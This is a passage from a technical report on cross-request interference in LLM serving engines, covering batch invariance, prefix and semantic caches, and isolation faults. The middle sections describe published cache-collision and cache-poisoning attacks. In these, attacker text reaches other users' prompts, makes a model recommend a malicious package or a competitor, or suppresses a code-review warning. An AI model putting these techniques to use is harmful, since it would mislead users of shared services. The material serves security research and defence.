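LLM-42 adds numbers in a different order for prompts than for generated tokens, which makes cached text a problem. When a user continues a conversation, the model's previous answer becomes part of the prompt. The values stored while generating that answer would differ from the ones the engine would compute by processing it as a prompt.

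None of these guarantees covers a change of hardware, kernel version or number format. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the bits, because it divides the sums differently. The TBIK kernels address this by using the same tree of additions for different numbers of GPUs. With Detent, changing the constants can also change the bits, and the operator must supply kernels that are already batch-invariant.

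*Detent*'s main tests used bfloat16, and the paper notes that batch-invariant serving in FP8 would also need per-token or fixed quantization scales.

### Testing bit by bit

To test for batch invariance, an engineer runs the same request in two different batches and compares every bit of the results. *Detent* uses 26 comparisons. Two repeat the same batch, 14 change the other requests in the batch, four move the request to another row, and six change how much of the prompt comes from a cache. Each compares the log probabilities of the first 16 tokens.

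Detent and both existing modes passed every comparison that applied to them. Standard SGLang failed 9 of 26 with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 of 26 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Standard vLLM failed 19 of 24 with Llama and 2 of 23 with Qwen, so a shorter test with Qwen could easily have found no failures. The passes with Qwen also suggest that a neighbour's text did not affect rounding by changing how many rows each expert received, at least with these kernels.

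Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts per model, each alone and in a batch of 32, generating at most eight tokens each time. They compared exact log probabilities, which can differ long before the text does. Comparing only the text would have required much longer outputs, since the answers about Richard Feynman in the last section were identical for 102 tokens.

Accuracy is less sensitive to load than text is. *Detent* reports a test of standard SGLang with Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

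No test can try every possible batch, so Bao and colleagues also analyze the source code. Their tool, BIEvolve, checks kernels written by AI agents. It rejects a kernel if a protected setting, such as the number of parts a sum is split into, depends on the batch size. It then runs the remaining kernels in several batches and compares the output bits. Adding the tool to three agent systems raised the share of batch-invariant kernels from 67.6% to 91.9%, while the kernels kept 91.8% of their original speedup.

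### Testing within a tolerance

Some tests allow small differences. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, examines models that answer several questions about a text in one request and return probabilities for each answer. Here a batch means the questions within that request, not requests from different users. Five kinds of test check whether the answer to one question changes when the model receives it alone, twice, in a different order, with different companions or in a batch of another size. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities, the model passes when

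$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| \le 0.05.$$

Feng reports that batch independence held for 19 of 21 openly released models and attributes the two exceptions to how those models process a batch. For example, if a model reads all the questions in one shared context, one question can affect another through attention. This effect can be large enough to make the model fail even a tolerant test, and it would remain even if every kernel were batch-invariant.

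Passing this test shows much less than passing a bitwise test. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.50 to 0.46, the distance is 0.04 and the model passes, although a service that acts on probabilities of at least 0.5 would make a different decision. Much smaller changes can also reveal another request's text, as the attack on shared quantization scales showed.

A tolerance is useful when the tester doesn't control the rest of the system. Feng sent identical requests to five hosted models, and two gave different probabilities each time, differing on average by 0.002 and 0.010. A bitwise test would fail those models even when the questions stayed the same, so it couldn't show whether changing the questions had any effect.

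## Shared caches: reusing work computed for someone else's request

Requests can affect each other even if they never share a batch, because engines save the results of one request and reuse them for another. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. A prefix cache keeps the attention keys and values (KV data) for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on real prompts in which requests from the same user shared prefixes in 9% to 60% of cases, and reuse across different users reached 30%.

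### Finding a match

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how that engine recognizes text it has already processed. It splits each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each block a cache key, which is a lookup number unrelated to attention keys. A hash function computes this number from an input of any length. For block $j$ with tokens $t_j$, the cache key is

$$h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ t_j,\ e_j),$$

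where $h_{j-1}$ is the previous block's key and $e_j$ holds any other information that affects the result. Because each key includes the previous one, the same 16 tokens normally get a different key after a different beginning.

vLLM caches only full blocks. In an example with blocks of four tokens, a 14-token prompt has the same first ten tokens as an earlier prompt. The engine reuses two blocks and computes the other six tokens, because only half of the third block matches.

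SGLang finds matching text with a radix tree instead of hashes. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes this tree, which stores token sequences and branches where they diverge. SGLang follows a new prompt's tokens through the tree to find the longest stored prefix.

### When reuse leaves the output unchanged

With a causal mask, the KV data for the first $L$ positions depend only on the first $L$ tokens, the model's weights $\theta$ and any adapter $a$, a small set of extra weights that specializes the model for a task:

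$$\mathrm{KV}_{1:L} = \phi(\theta, a, x_{1:L}).$$

If two blocks have equal cache keys only when their prefixes, models and adapters are all equal, then in exact arithmetic the stored KV data match what the engine would have computed for the new request, and reusing them leaves the output unchanged. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) makes this argument for a fixed model with deterministic kernels. Non-interference can therefore hold even when one user's request reuses KV data computed for another's.

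If the cache key left out the adapter, two customers could send the same prompt to different adapters, and the second would get KV data computed with the first customer's adapter. vLLM includes the adapter's ID in the key for this reason. Reusing KV data from a different model can also reduce quality. *KVShareArena* (2026) gave one Qwen3 model KV data from a coding model with the same architecture but a different training run, which lowered the answer scores of every reuse method it tested. Ordinary prefix caching within one model showed no significant loss of quality compared with recomputing everything.

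The argument also fails if the KV data depend on more than the prefix. Suppose an expert drops a token from a company's standard instructions because tokens from another request in the batch have filled its capacity. The engine stores the altered KV data and may reuse them for every later request that begins with those instructions. A quantization scale computed from the whole batch could have the same effect. A prefix cache can therefore extend these channels beyond the batch that caused them.

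### Four rules for a shared cache

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied caches in widely used serving software and proposed four design rules. They write a cache key as $k = H(S(d, m), \mathit{id})$, where $S$ turns the data $d$ and its metadata $m$ into a sequence of bytes, and $\mathit{id}$ identifies the customer or group.

| Rule | Requirement | What can happen otherwise |
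|---|---|---|
| Sound serialization | Inputs with the same bytes must mean the same thing | Two different images get the same key |
| Separate namespaces | Different customers must get different keys | One customer can reach or poison another's entries |
| Collision-resistant hashing | Different bytes must have only a negligible chance of getting the same key | A prompt receives KV data from different text |
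| Safe retrieval | The cache must return an entry only for a match that satisfies the other rules | A user receives the answer to a different question |

A prefix cache that breaks only the namespace rule still returns the right KV data, because equal keys mean equal text. But a hit is faster than a miss, so response times can reveal what other customers have sent. Any other fault can also spread between customers.

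Wu and colleagues also see a risk in tokenizers that replace every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, because different strings can then get the same cache key. In a prefix cache this can't change the output, because the model receives only the tokens and would treat those strings alike even without a cache.

### Hash functions that allow collisions

There are more possible texts than hash values, so some texts must share a value. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 makes these collisions practically impossible to find. Other hash functions are faster and make accidental collisions rare, but someone who searches for a collision may find one. Wu and colleagues surveyed the functions that engines used for prefix keys.

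| Engine | Hash function for prefix keys | Vulnerable to collisions, according to the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in function | yes |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in function | yes |
| AIBrix | xxHash | yes |
| Text Generation Inference | xxHash | yes |
| RTP-LLM | Jenkins hash | yes |
| TensorRT-LLM | similar to FNV | no |
| SGLang | none listed | no |

Accidental collisions are too rare to matter in practice. Kodem's *CVE-2025-25183*, a security company's page about the vLLM flaw, estimates one collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 prompts averaging 300 tokens. A simple calculation for 64-bit keys and 16-token blocks agrees. The cache holds about 940,000 blocks and each request looks up about 19, which gives about 18 million chances to collide per request, each with a probability of 1 in $2^{64}$.

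Python 3.12 made it easier to cause collisions deliberately in vLLM, which computed the first block's key using `None` as the starting value. Up to Python 3.11, the hash of `None` came from a memory address and normally varied each time the program started. Since Python 3.12 it has been a constant, so an attacker can work out the keys in advance.

MITRE's official record of this flaw, *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025, CVE-2025-25183), lists all vLLM versions before 0.7.2 as affected. It is dated 7 February 2025 and rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, partly because an attack is complex.

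### Giving users the attacker's instructions

Wu and colleagues tested cache-key collisions on vLLM 0.6.4 with Python 3.12 and a small Qwen model. They searched for a block of harmful text with the same cache key as a block in a target prompt. The search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05. The attack had a 100% cache-hit rate.

In one test, the target used the structure of the published instructions for xAI's Grok 3 chatbot, in which one block gave the current date. The attacker sent a request with that block replaced by a claim that a common software package had a new name, which could lead the model to recommend a malicious package. After that request filled the cache entry, a request with the genuine instructions received the KV data for the attacker's block. The model's attention therefore used data computed from the attacker's tokens, even though the engine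 had the correct tokens for the user's request.

A single collision can also affect later blocks. Each later key depends on the previous key, not directly on the earlier text, so if both prompts continue with the same tokens, their later keys also match. The engine can then reuse more KV data that was computed after the attacker's text.

In another test, a model reviewed code for security problems. It warned about a malicious import when the cache was empty. But when the researchers first submitted harmless code with a colliding cache key, the model no longer reported the import.

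They also made a malicious block collide with an earlier, harmless block in the same request. The engine used the harmless block's KV data for both, so the model never processed the malicious text. A model diagram shows a path from that text to the answer, but reusing the cached data removed that path.

These tests are convincing evidence that a prefix cache can carry chosen instructions from one request to another. They are weaker evidence of the danger to an actual service, because the researchers used their own servers and the 100% figure measures cache lookups, not the share of users an attacker would mislead. A real attacker would have to know the target prompt, share a cache with the victim and fill the entry before a legitimate request did. Dates in standard instructions make it easier to fill the entry first, because they create a new entry every day.

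### Different images with the same bytes

A strong hash function doesn't help if the engine hashes only part of the input. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic function, but included only the pixel data and left out the width, height and colour mode.

Suppose an image consists of the six pixels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 is black and 0 is white. In rows of three, the black pixels form a vertical line. In rows of two, they form a diagonal. The bytes are the same, so any hash function gives both images the same key. Some image formats also store colours as numbers that refer to a separate palette, so changing the palette changes the picture but not the pixel data.

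Wu and colleagues used this flaw against a model that checked photographs for dogs. They changed the dimensions of a dog photograph to make it unrecognizable, and the model found no dog. When they submitted the original, the engine reused the cached data from the distorted version, and the model again found no dog. With an empty cache, it had recognized the dog immediately.

MITRE's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) lists this flaw as CVE-2025-46722, with medium severity, affecting versions from 0.7.0 up to but not including 0.9.0. Wu and colleagues report using vLLM 0.6.4 in their experiments, which predates that range, so either the record is incomplete or they used another version for the image test.

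### What the developers changed

The developers of vLLM, SGLang, AIBrix, RTP-LLM, LMDeploy and GPTCache confirmed the vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues reported. By the time the researchers published, vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache had adopted fixes.

vLLM and AIBrix added an option to include a secret random number in the hash, which stops an attacker from preparing a collision in advance. The attacker would have to search by sending requests to the live service. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $88 million for a cache of 50,000 entries averaging 400 tokens.

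vLLM later added SHA-256, for which finding any colliding pair would take about $2^{128}$ computations. vLLM has used it by default since version 0.11. Operators can still choose the faster, non-cryptographic xxHash, but the documentation warns that collisions could leak private information between customers.

SHA-256 takes about ten times as long as the old function, but hashing is a small part of the work. It adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or one to two milliseconds for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

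For images, vLLM now converts every picture to the same colour format and includes its dimensions in the hash. TensorRT-LLM adopted the same method.

### Correct matches that change the rounding

Even when the text, model and adapter all match, a cache hit can change the bits of the result. The stored KV data may have been computed in a batch of a different size, where the kernels added numbers in a different order. A hit also leaves fewer tokens to process, which can change the rounding for those tokens.

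Suppose a kernel splits its sums when it has fewer than 64 rows. A prompt of 100 tokens normally gives it 100 rows, so it doesn't split the sums. If another user has recently sent the first 80 tokens, the engine processes only the remaining 20, so the kernel splits its sums and adds the products in a different order.

Engine documentation differs on whether reusing a cache can change a model's output. vLLM's documentation calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch" that won't change outputs. The server documentation for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, warns that reusing a prompt's cache can cause nondeterministic results, because the logits may not be bit-for-bit identical when the batch size changes, for example between reading a prompt and generating text. The program still reuses prompt caches by default.

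vLLM's statement is correct in exact arithmetic, and the warning describes what ordinary kernels do. vLLM can also cache blocks that contain generated tokens, so a continued conversation can run into the mismatch described earlier for LLM-42.

Measurements of related effects support the warning. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared generation with and without a KV cache in 16-bit precision. The chosen tokens eventually diverged for every model, decoding strategy and input tested. Using 32-bit precision reduced the numerical divergence by at least eight orders of magnitude. But the study compared caching with no caching at all, so it doesn't show how often reusing another user's cached prefix changes an answer. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* predicts only tiny changes to the logits and treats them as negligible if the most probable token stays the same. As with other rounding differences,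 a tiny change can alter which token is most probable when two are nearly tied.

Batch-invariant kernels can remove the difference if they also give the same bits however the engine divides a prompt. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* states that its deterministic mode works with both the prefix cache and chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces. That mode also passed *Detent*'s bitwise tests with cached prompts.

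Without such kernels, an output can depend on whether someone else recently sent the same prefix. A user who can see exact log probabilities might be able to tell a cache hit from a miss without measuring response times.

### Separate keys for separate customers

An operator can keep customers' cache entries apart by adding a cache salt, a value that becomes part of the key. vLLM includes the salt in the first block's hash, and because each later key depends on the one before it, the salt affects them all. Only requests with the same salt can then reuse each other's KV data. A company could give all its employees one salt, or a public service could give each customer a different one.

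vLLM says that salting protects users "without compromising performance". This is true of the extra hashing, but separate salts prevent customers from sharing work. Suppose 1,000 customers use the same 1,600-token instructions. With a common cache, the engine processes those instructions once and stores 100 blocks. With a separate salt for each customer, it processes 1.6 million tokens and needs 100,000 blocks to keep every copy.

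Pennas and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by separating all users' caches, compared with a more selective method. Their system records who created each cached prefix, flags suspicious reuse across users, and stops sharing the flagged prefixes but not the others. It achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than separating all users. The loss for a particular service depends on how much its customers' prompts overlap.

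Salts don't completely isolate customers, because their cache entries still compete for memory. When vLLM runs out of space, it removes the least recently used block that no active request is using, whichever customer it belongs to. One customer's traffic can therefore turn another's cache hit into a miss and change the rounding. An operator can prevent this by using kernels that produce the same bits for hits and misses, or by giving each customer a separate cache, though that may leave memory unused.

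### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for similar questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. If a new question's vector is close enough to a stored one, the service returns the stored answer without running the language model.

Influence between users is therefore part of the design. Someone who asks how to pause a subscription might receive an answer written for someone who asked how to cancel one. Even if the two questions mean the same thing, the second user's answer depends on how the first user phrased the question. Better hashing can't remove this influence, because the cache is designed to match different inputs.

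Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. They used 100 customer questions about cancelling a subscription. The attacker filled the cache with similar questions, each with an added instruction that made the language model recommend a competitor. The cache returned a stored answer if the similarity score exceeded 0.8, the default threshold.

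The paper's introduction gives a poisoned-hit rate of 75% at this threshold, but its detailed results give an average of 66% and a maximum of 72%. Creating 500 poisoned entries cost about $0.75. The researchers tested the poisoned and ordinary entries separately. In a busy service that holds both, an ordinary entry might often be the closer match, which would reduce the attacker's success.

Semantic caches can be less precise when a service adds retrieved documents to each question, because if two different questions lead to the same documents, most of the combined text is identical. In the tests, adding documents raised the average similarity from about 0.77 to 0.83, and an attacker then needed only 100 poisoned entries for a comparable success rate. The documents also corrected some answers, but 92% of the responses from poisoned entries still contained the attacker's recommendation.

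Raising the similarity threshold reduced poisoned hits, but it also reduced useful ones. GPTCache has since adopted an optional filter from Wu and colleagues, in which a language model checks each match before the service returns the answer. The filter reduced the average poisoned-hit rate from 66% to 27%. It also delays the answer by about 0.2 to 3 seconds, depending on the model and platform, which offsets some of the time the cache saves.

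## Stale memory and misdelivered answers: isolation faults in running services

A prefix cache deliberately reuses work from one request in later ones. Serving software also reuses memory blocks and network connections, which should carry nothing over from their last user. If the software fails to track what they contain, one person's data can enter the computation for another person's request or appear on another person's screen.

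An isolation fault can make an answer wrong or send a correct answer to the wrong user. Suppose Ann asks for 2 + 2 and Ben asks for the capital of France.

| Fault | Ann receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Paris |
| Wrong computation | 5 | Paris |
| Misdelivery | Paris | 4 |

Let $y_i$ be the answer the engine computes for request $i$, and let $d(i)$ be the request whose answer the software sends to user $i$. That user sees $y_{d(i)}$. A wrong computation changes $y_i$, while misdelivery means that $d(i) \neq i$. The function $F$ from the first section describes only $y_i$, so a proof that $F$ does not depend on other requests doesn't rule out misdelivery. Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers both faults because it concerns what each user sees.

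### Testing engines with timed sets of requests

GRIEF, a fuzzer from May 2026, found the stalled engine loop described in the first section. A fuzzer runs software on many varied inputs and looks for failures. GRIEF also uses signals from inside the running engine to choose which inputs to vary next.

GRIEF varies a whole schedule of requests, including their start times, prompt lengths, adapters and cancellations, whereas most fuzzers vary a single file or program call. Testing requests one at a time would miss faults that appear only when several valid requests overlap in a particular way. GRIEF automatically checks for crashes, hangs, severe slowdowns and unexpected changes in the output, then replays suspicious schedules under controlled conditions to check whether the failure recurs.

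GRIEF's developers tested vLLM and SGLang and claim to have found 15 vulnerabilities, although their table of findings adds up to 13. They say the vLLM and SGLang developers confirmed ten, and that two received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In one test, a single client repeating one valid request raised other users' median wait for a first token from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds, and only 16 of those users' requests got a first token in 47 minutes.

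A crash in SGLang illustrates how much the timing can matter. It required four conditions at once:

- an almost full KV cache
- prompts of very different lengths
- simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters
- six requests for one of those adapters within a few milliseconds

The server could handle each condition separately, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters in memory. A batch then exceeded the engine's adapter limit, and an internal check stopped the server. GRIEF found the fault in about two minutes, and replaying the 53 events crashed a new server in about ten seconds. Without that check, the server might have kept running with inconsistent records and returned wrong answers.

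### Separating contamination from rounding

A crash is easy to recognize, but a changed answer may only reflect harmless rounding. GRIEF therefore reruns the affected request under clean conditions and finds the first token at which the two outputs differ. It then checks whether the token from the original run scored nearly as high as the top token in the clean replay.

Let $a$ be the token that the clean replay chose and $b$ the token from the original run. Using the clean replay's probabilities for both, the gap is

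$$\Delta = \log p(a) - \log p(b).$$

This equals the difference between the two logits, so rounding can swap the tokens only if $\Delta \le 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that rounding can change either logit (see the section on rounding). The table uses an assumed value of $\varepsilon = 0.0625$, the bfloat16 step in the earlier example, so the limit is 0.125. The probabilities and the limit are illustrative.

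| Clean replay's probability for its own token | Its probability for the original run's token | Gap | Could rounding explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9.16 | no |

Only the first difference is useful for this test, because after it the model continues from two different texts.

The rule can miss real contamination, because stale data can also change the result of a near-tie. GRIEF's developers accept this and describe their confirmation process as conservative. A large gap rules out ordinary rounding but doesn't identify the cause. For example, the compiler bug that sometimes dropped Claude's most probable token could produce a large gap without any stale data.

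### Mathematics problems beside a trigger request

The developers' main experiment on corrupted output used a suspected KV-cache fault in vLLM. They gave Qwen3-8B problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with known answers, and from a harder version of it. Each problem ran under three conditions, with ten trials of each:

- alone
- beside a normal request
- beside a trigger request that caused the engine to reuse cache memory in the suspect way

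An answer counted as corrupted if it had been stable under the first two conditions and then either had a wrong final value or lacked the usual final-answer marker. Answers stayed stable alongside a normal request, but some changed alongside the trigger. The server reported no error when this happened, and the text usually remained fluent.

The corrupted answers took three forms. In some, the model confidently gave a wrong value. One problem asked how many baby outfits a woman had after receiving 24 from a friend, twice that number at a party and 15 from her mother. When the request ran alone, the model added 24, 48 and 15 to get 87. When it ran alongside the trigger, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63.

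In others, the reasoning became repetitive or changed length. In one case, the model correctly calculated that some chickens needed 20 more cups of feed, then began questioning that result and repeating the calculation until the output was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer. The model had never reached that conclusion, so the error came partly from the scoring method.

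In the third form, the model answered before reasoning. On a problem about planting trees, it first gave a wrong total of 3,200, then worked out the correct total of 1,240 and noticed the conflict. A program that reads only the first marked answer would record 3,200.

The developers present these cases as examples and don't say what share of problems the trigger affected. The experiment therefore can't show how often users would get wrong answers, particularly since the developers designed the schedule to cause the fault.

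### Three triggers with the same effect

To find out whether the trigger's text determined the corrupted output, the developers repeated the affected schedules with three unrelated trigger prompts: the fuzzer's original prompt, a repeated artificial marker string, and a long sequence of digits. Each affected request gave exactly the same corrupted output all three times.

The identical results suggest that the trigger did harm by being present in the schedule, regardless of its wording. If so, an attacker could disturb an answer but not choose its content. If the victim's model had been following instructions in the trigger, different instructions should have produced different answers. If the trigger's text had leaked directly, the marker string or the digits might have appeared in the victim's output.

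The result also makes it less likely that the victim's request read the trigger's own keys and values from stale memory, because different trigger tokens would have supplied different numbers. Stale memory is still possible, since those differences might have been too small to change any word, or the leftover data might have come from another request.

Ordinary rounding could also produce identical results, because three triggers that gave the batch the same shape would change the rounding in the same way, whatever their text. The output stayed stable when it ran beside a normal request, but that is evidence against rounding only if the normal request gave the kernels the same shapes as the trigger did. Readers can't check this because the developers withheld the exact trigger for security reasons.

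The published examples don't settle the question either. The table shows where the two versions of each answer first differ.

| Problem | Word or number when run alone | Word or number beside the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Baby outfits | "times" | "multiplied" |
| Chicken feed | "3" | "20" |
| Tree planting | "school" | "total" |

Either option in each pair could be reasonable at that point in the text. The chicken answer, for example, multiplies the same two numbers in a different order. A near-tie there is plausible, and the model could have gone wrong later because it was continuing from different words. The confirmation rule could test this, but it needs the log probabilities at those positions, and the examples include only the text.

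*Detent*'s test of standard SGLang under different loads showed that rounding can change final answers too. The GRIEF experiment is still good evidence that a particular neighbour can change a victim's answer, which already violates non-interference, but it is weaker evidence that stale memory was responsible.

### A vulnerability record that changed

GRIEF's developers identify this fault as CVE-2026-7141. The official record, reproduced in a public database by GCVE (2026), dates from 27 April 2026 and covers vLLM versions up to 0.19.0. It classifies the fault as the use of an uninitialized resource, which means a program reads memory before writing the data that should be there, and so gets whatever the previous user of that memory left behind.

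*CVE-2026-7141*, a page by the security company SentinelOne, describes how this could happen. When vLLM gives a used KV-cache block to a new request, the block may still hold old keys and values. With blocks of 16 tokens, a 20-token prompt fills one block and four places in the next, leaving 12 places with old data.

Attention normally masks those places by giving them a weight of zero. Suppose it combines two real values, 2 and 4, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and one leftover value with weight 0. The result is 2.6 even if the leftover value is 900. But if the leftover value is infinity, multiplying it by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and adding NaN to 2.6 also gives NaN. A weight of zero therefore blocks a value's influence only when that value is finite.

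This mechanism doesn't easily explain the experiment. A NaN tends to spread through later calculations, so it would normally cause an error or meaningless text, not a fluent answer of 63 outfits. SentinelOne also classifies the fault as remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run their own program on the server. The official record doesn't support that label and rates the possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low.

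The databases initially reported a fix. VulDB, which assigned the CVE number, said in its April entry that a patch could eliminate the problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) links that patch to a contributor's own copy of the vLLM code and lists version 0.19.1 as fixed. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail*, also recommends the patch in the version last modified in June.

The official record changed on 25 August and now states that the proposed patch did not fix the issue and that the vulnerability's existence is disputed. It quotes an unnamed third party, who argues that the outputs could differ because vLLM groups requests by arrival time. Different groupings can lead vLLM to use different kernels, which can change the rounding. OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), also marks the vulnerability as disputed.

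Upgrading to 0.19.1, as GitLab advises, may therefore not remove the fault. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* rates the issue as moderate and offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria. It also warns of possible information disclosure, but in the GRIEF experiment the changed answers showed no sign of the trigger's text.

The third party points users to vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes as a beta feature. Running the trigger schedule with this setting would help test whether batch-dependent rounding changes the victim's answer. If the answer still changed, rounding would be an unlikely cause, provided the setting supported that model and hardware. If the answer stopped changing, rounding would be a more likely cause but wouldn't be proven, because the setting also replaces kernels that might have been reading old data.

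A more direct test would fill every released cache block with a known number before the engine reuses it. If changing that number changed the victim's logits while the schedule and kernels stayed the same, the engine must be reading leftover memory. Clearing blocks before reuse would close the channel but would require extra memory writes. An engine could avoid most of those writes if its attention kernels skipped unused positions entirely.

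### How a cancelled request exposed ChatGPT users' data

The clearest confirmed case of misdelivery happened outside the neural network. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to communicate with Redis. Redis kept copies of user information in memory so the servers didn't have to query the main database each time.

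The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them for different requests. Each connection worked like two queues, one for outgoing requests and one for replies. The server sent a request, took the next reply and returned the connection to the pool.

If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. The table shows three users whose requests go through the same connection.

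| Request | Reply the server reads | Reply left on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's, cancelled after sending | none | Ann's |
| Ben's | Ann's | Ben's |
| Carol's | Ben's | Carol's |

Redis computed every reply correctly, but each one reached the wrong person. According to OpenAI, the mismatch usually caused a server error. But sometimes the leftover reply had the data type that the next request expected, so the server accepted it.

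At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. This gave each connection a small chance of returning bad data. The company took ChatGPT offline later that day. OpenAI's status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), records that service was fully restored on 21 March while work on past conversations continued.

The fault may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. on 20 March. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose details someone else actually saw was extremely low. The payment information could include a person's name, email and payment addresses, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Full card numbers were never exposed.

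Users might also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation, and some subscription emails went to the wrong people. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone receiving the model's answer to another person's prompt, so the incident is evidence about the software around the model, not the model itself.

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added checks that the data returned by Redis belonged to the user who requested it. It also checked its logs to confirm that only the right users could see each message, and combined several data sources to identify the people affected. OpenAI's account is much stronger evidence than screenshots of unexpected output because it gives a detailed mechanism, a time window and a fix.

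The library's first fix was incomplete. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-28858* reports that redis-py 4.5.3 and two related releases changed how the library handled pipelines, in which a program sends several commands together. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023) shows that version 4.5.3 could still send a reply to the wrong client after an ordinary command was cancelled. The maintainers fixed this in versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4. To be safe after a cancellation, the library must either read and discard the unread reply before reusing the connection, or close the connection and open a new one.

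### Reports about Claude and Gemini

Anthropic had a service incident on 5 June 2026 that affected several Claude models, and cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes screenshots and first-hand reports of API customers receiving text that appeared to answer someone else's request.

Anthropic's status page listed the incident as "elevated errors". Pingoru's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), a copy of the early status updates, says that Anthropic began investigating at 15:19 UTC and had identified the issue by 15:43. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, the official report did not mention any exposure of customer data. Anthropic had not confirmed any such exposure, according to cside, which sells software for monitoring web pages.

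The reports are consistent with misdelivery, but an unrelated answer isn't enough to prove it. A model can also produce unrelated text if it receives a damaged or incomplete prompt, or if the code that chooses its tokens malfunctions. Matching the unexpected answer to another customer's logged request would be stronger evidence, but only Anthropic, or two customers who compared their records, could do that.

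In a post on Google's developer forum, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, a developer describes using Gemini to write financial profiles from freshly collected research. Two calls about the same preferred stock, one hour and 50 minutes apart, returned identical text in 20 of 24 fields.

The second answer gave the stock's price as $14.23, the figure in the first call's research, although the research sent with the second call listed $14.26. The developer reports finding none of the first call's figures in the second prompt. Long passages normally vary between calls at the temperature used, 1.0, so chance is unlikely to explain so much identical text.

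The service doesn't seem to have sent the same stored response twice, because the responses had different identification numbers and the calls used different amounts of input and internal reasoning.

| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the research supplied | $14.23 | $14.26 |
| Price in the answer | $14.23 | $14.23 |
| Input tokens | 11,897 | 15,067 |
| Reasoning tokens | 6,855 | 4,982 |

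Neither response reported any cached tokens. The developer saw similar repetition with another stock after gaps of 44 minutes and three days, but not after a gap of 26 minutes. A prefix cache with correct keys wouldn't explain the old price, because it reuses stored work only up to the point where the prompts differ.

The developer checked their own code for caches and inspected the outgoing requests, but could not see inside Google's service. This is an unconfirmed report by one user, and a fault in the developer's own software remains possible. All the repeated content came from that developer's earlier calls, so even if the service caused the problem, the report is evidence that one request affected a later one from the same customer, not that data leaked between customers.

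### Checks for computation and delivery

Batch-invariant kernels can help engineers find contamination. With ordinary kernels, a tester has to decide whether each changed token was a near-tie that rounding could have flipped. If the kernels give the same bits in every batch, rounding can't explain a difference between a request's output when it runs alone and its output in a busy schedule. The tester can then treat any changed bit in the logits as a possible fault, even if the text stays the same.

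They don't prevent misdelivery, because an answer can be correct to the last bit and still reach the wrong person. The software has to keep an identifier with each request and its reply, and check that the identifiers match before it delivers the reply. This check would have stopped Ben from receiving Ann's data, but it wouldn't have caught the answer of 63 outfits, which went to the right user. It can also fail if the software attaches the wrong identifier.

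Customers can check for some of these faults themselves. The developer who reported the Gemini problem now tests whether figures from each prompt appear in the answer and rejects answers that fail. This could catch a reply based on another request's data, whether the service computed it wrongly or sent it to the wrong person. A customer could also put a random code in each prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A code from a different request would strongly suggest that the service had mixed the two up. A missing code is weaker evidence, because the model may have ignored the instruction.
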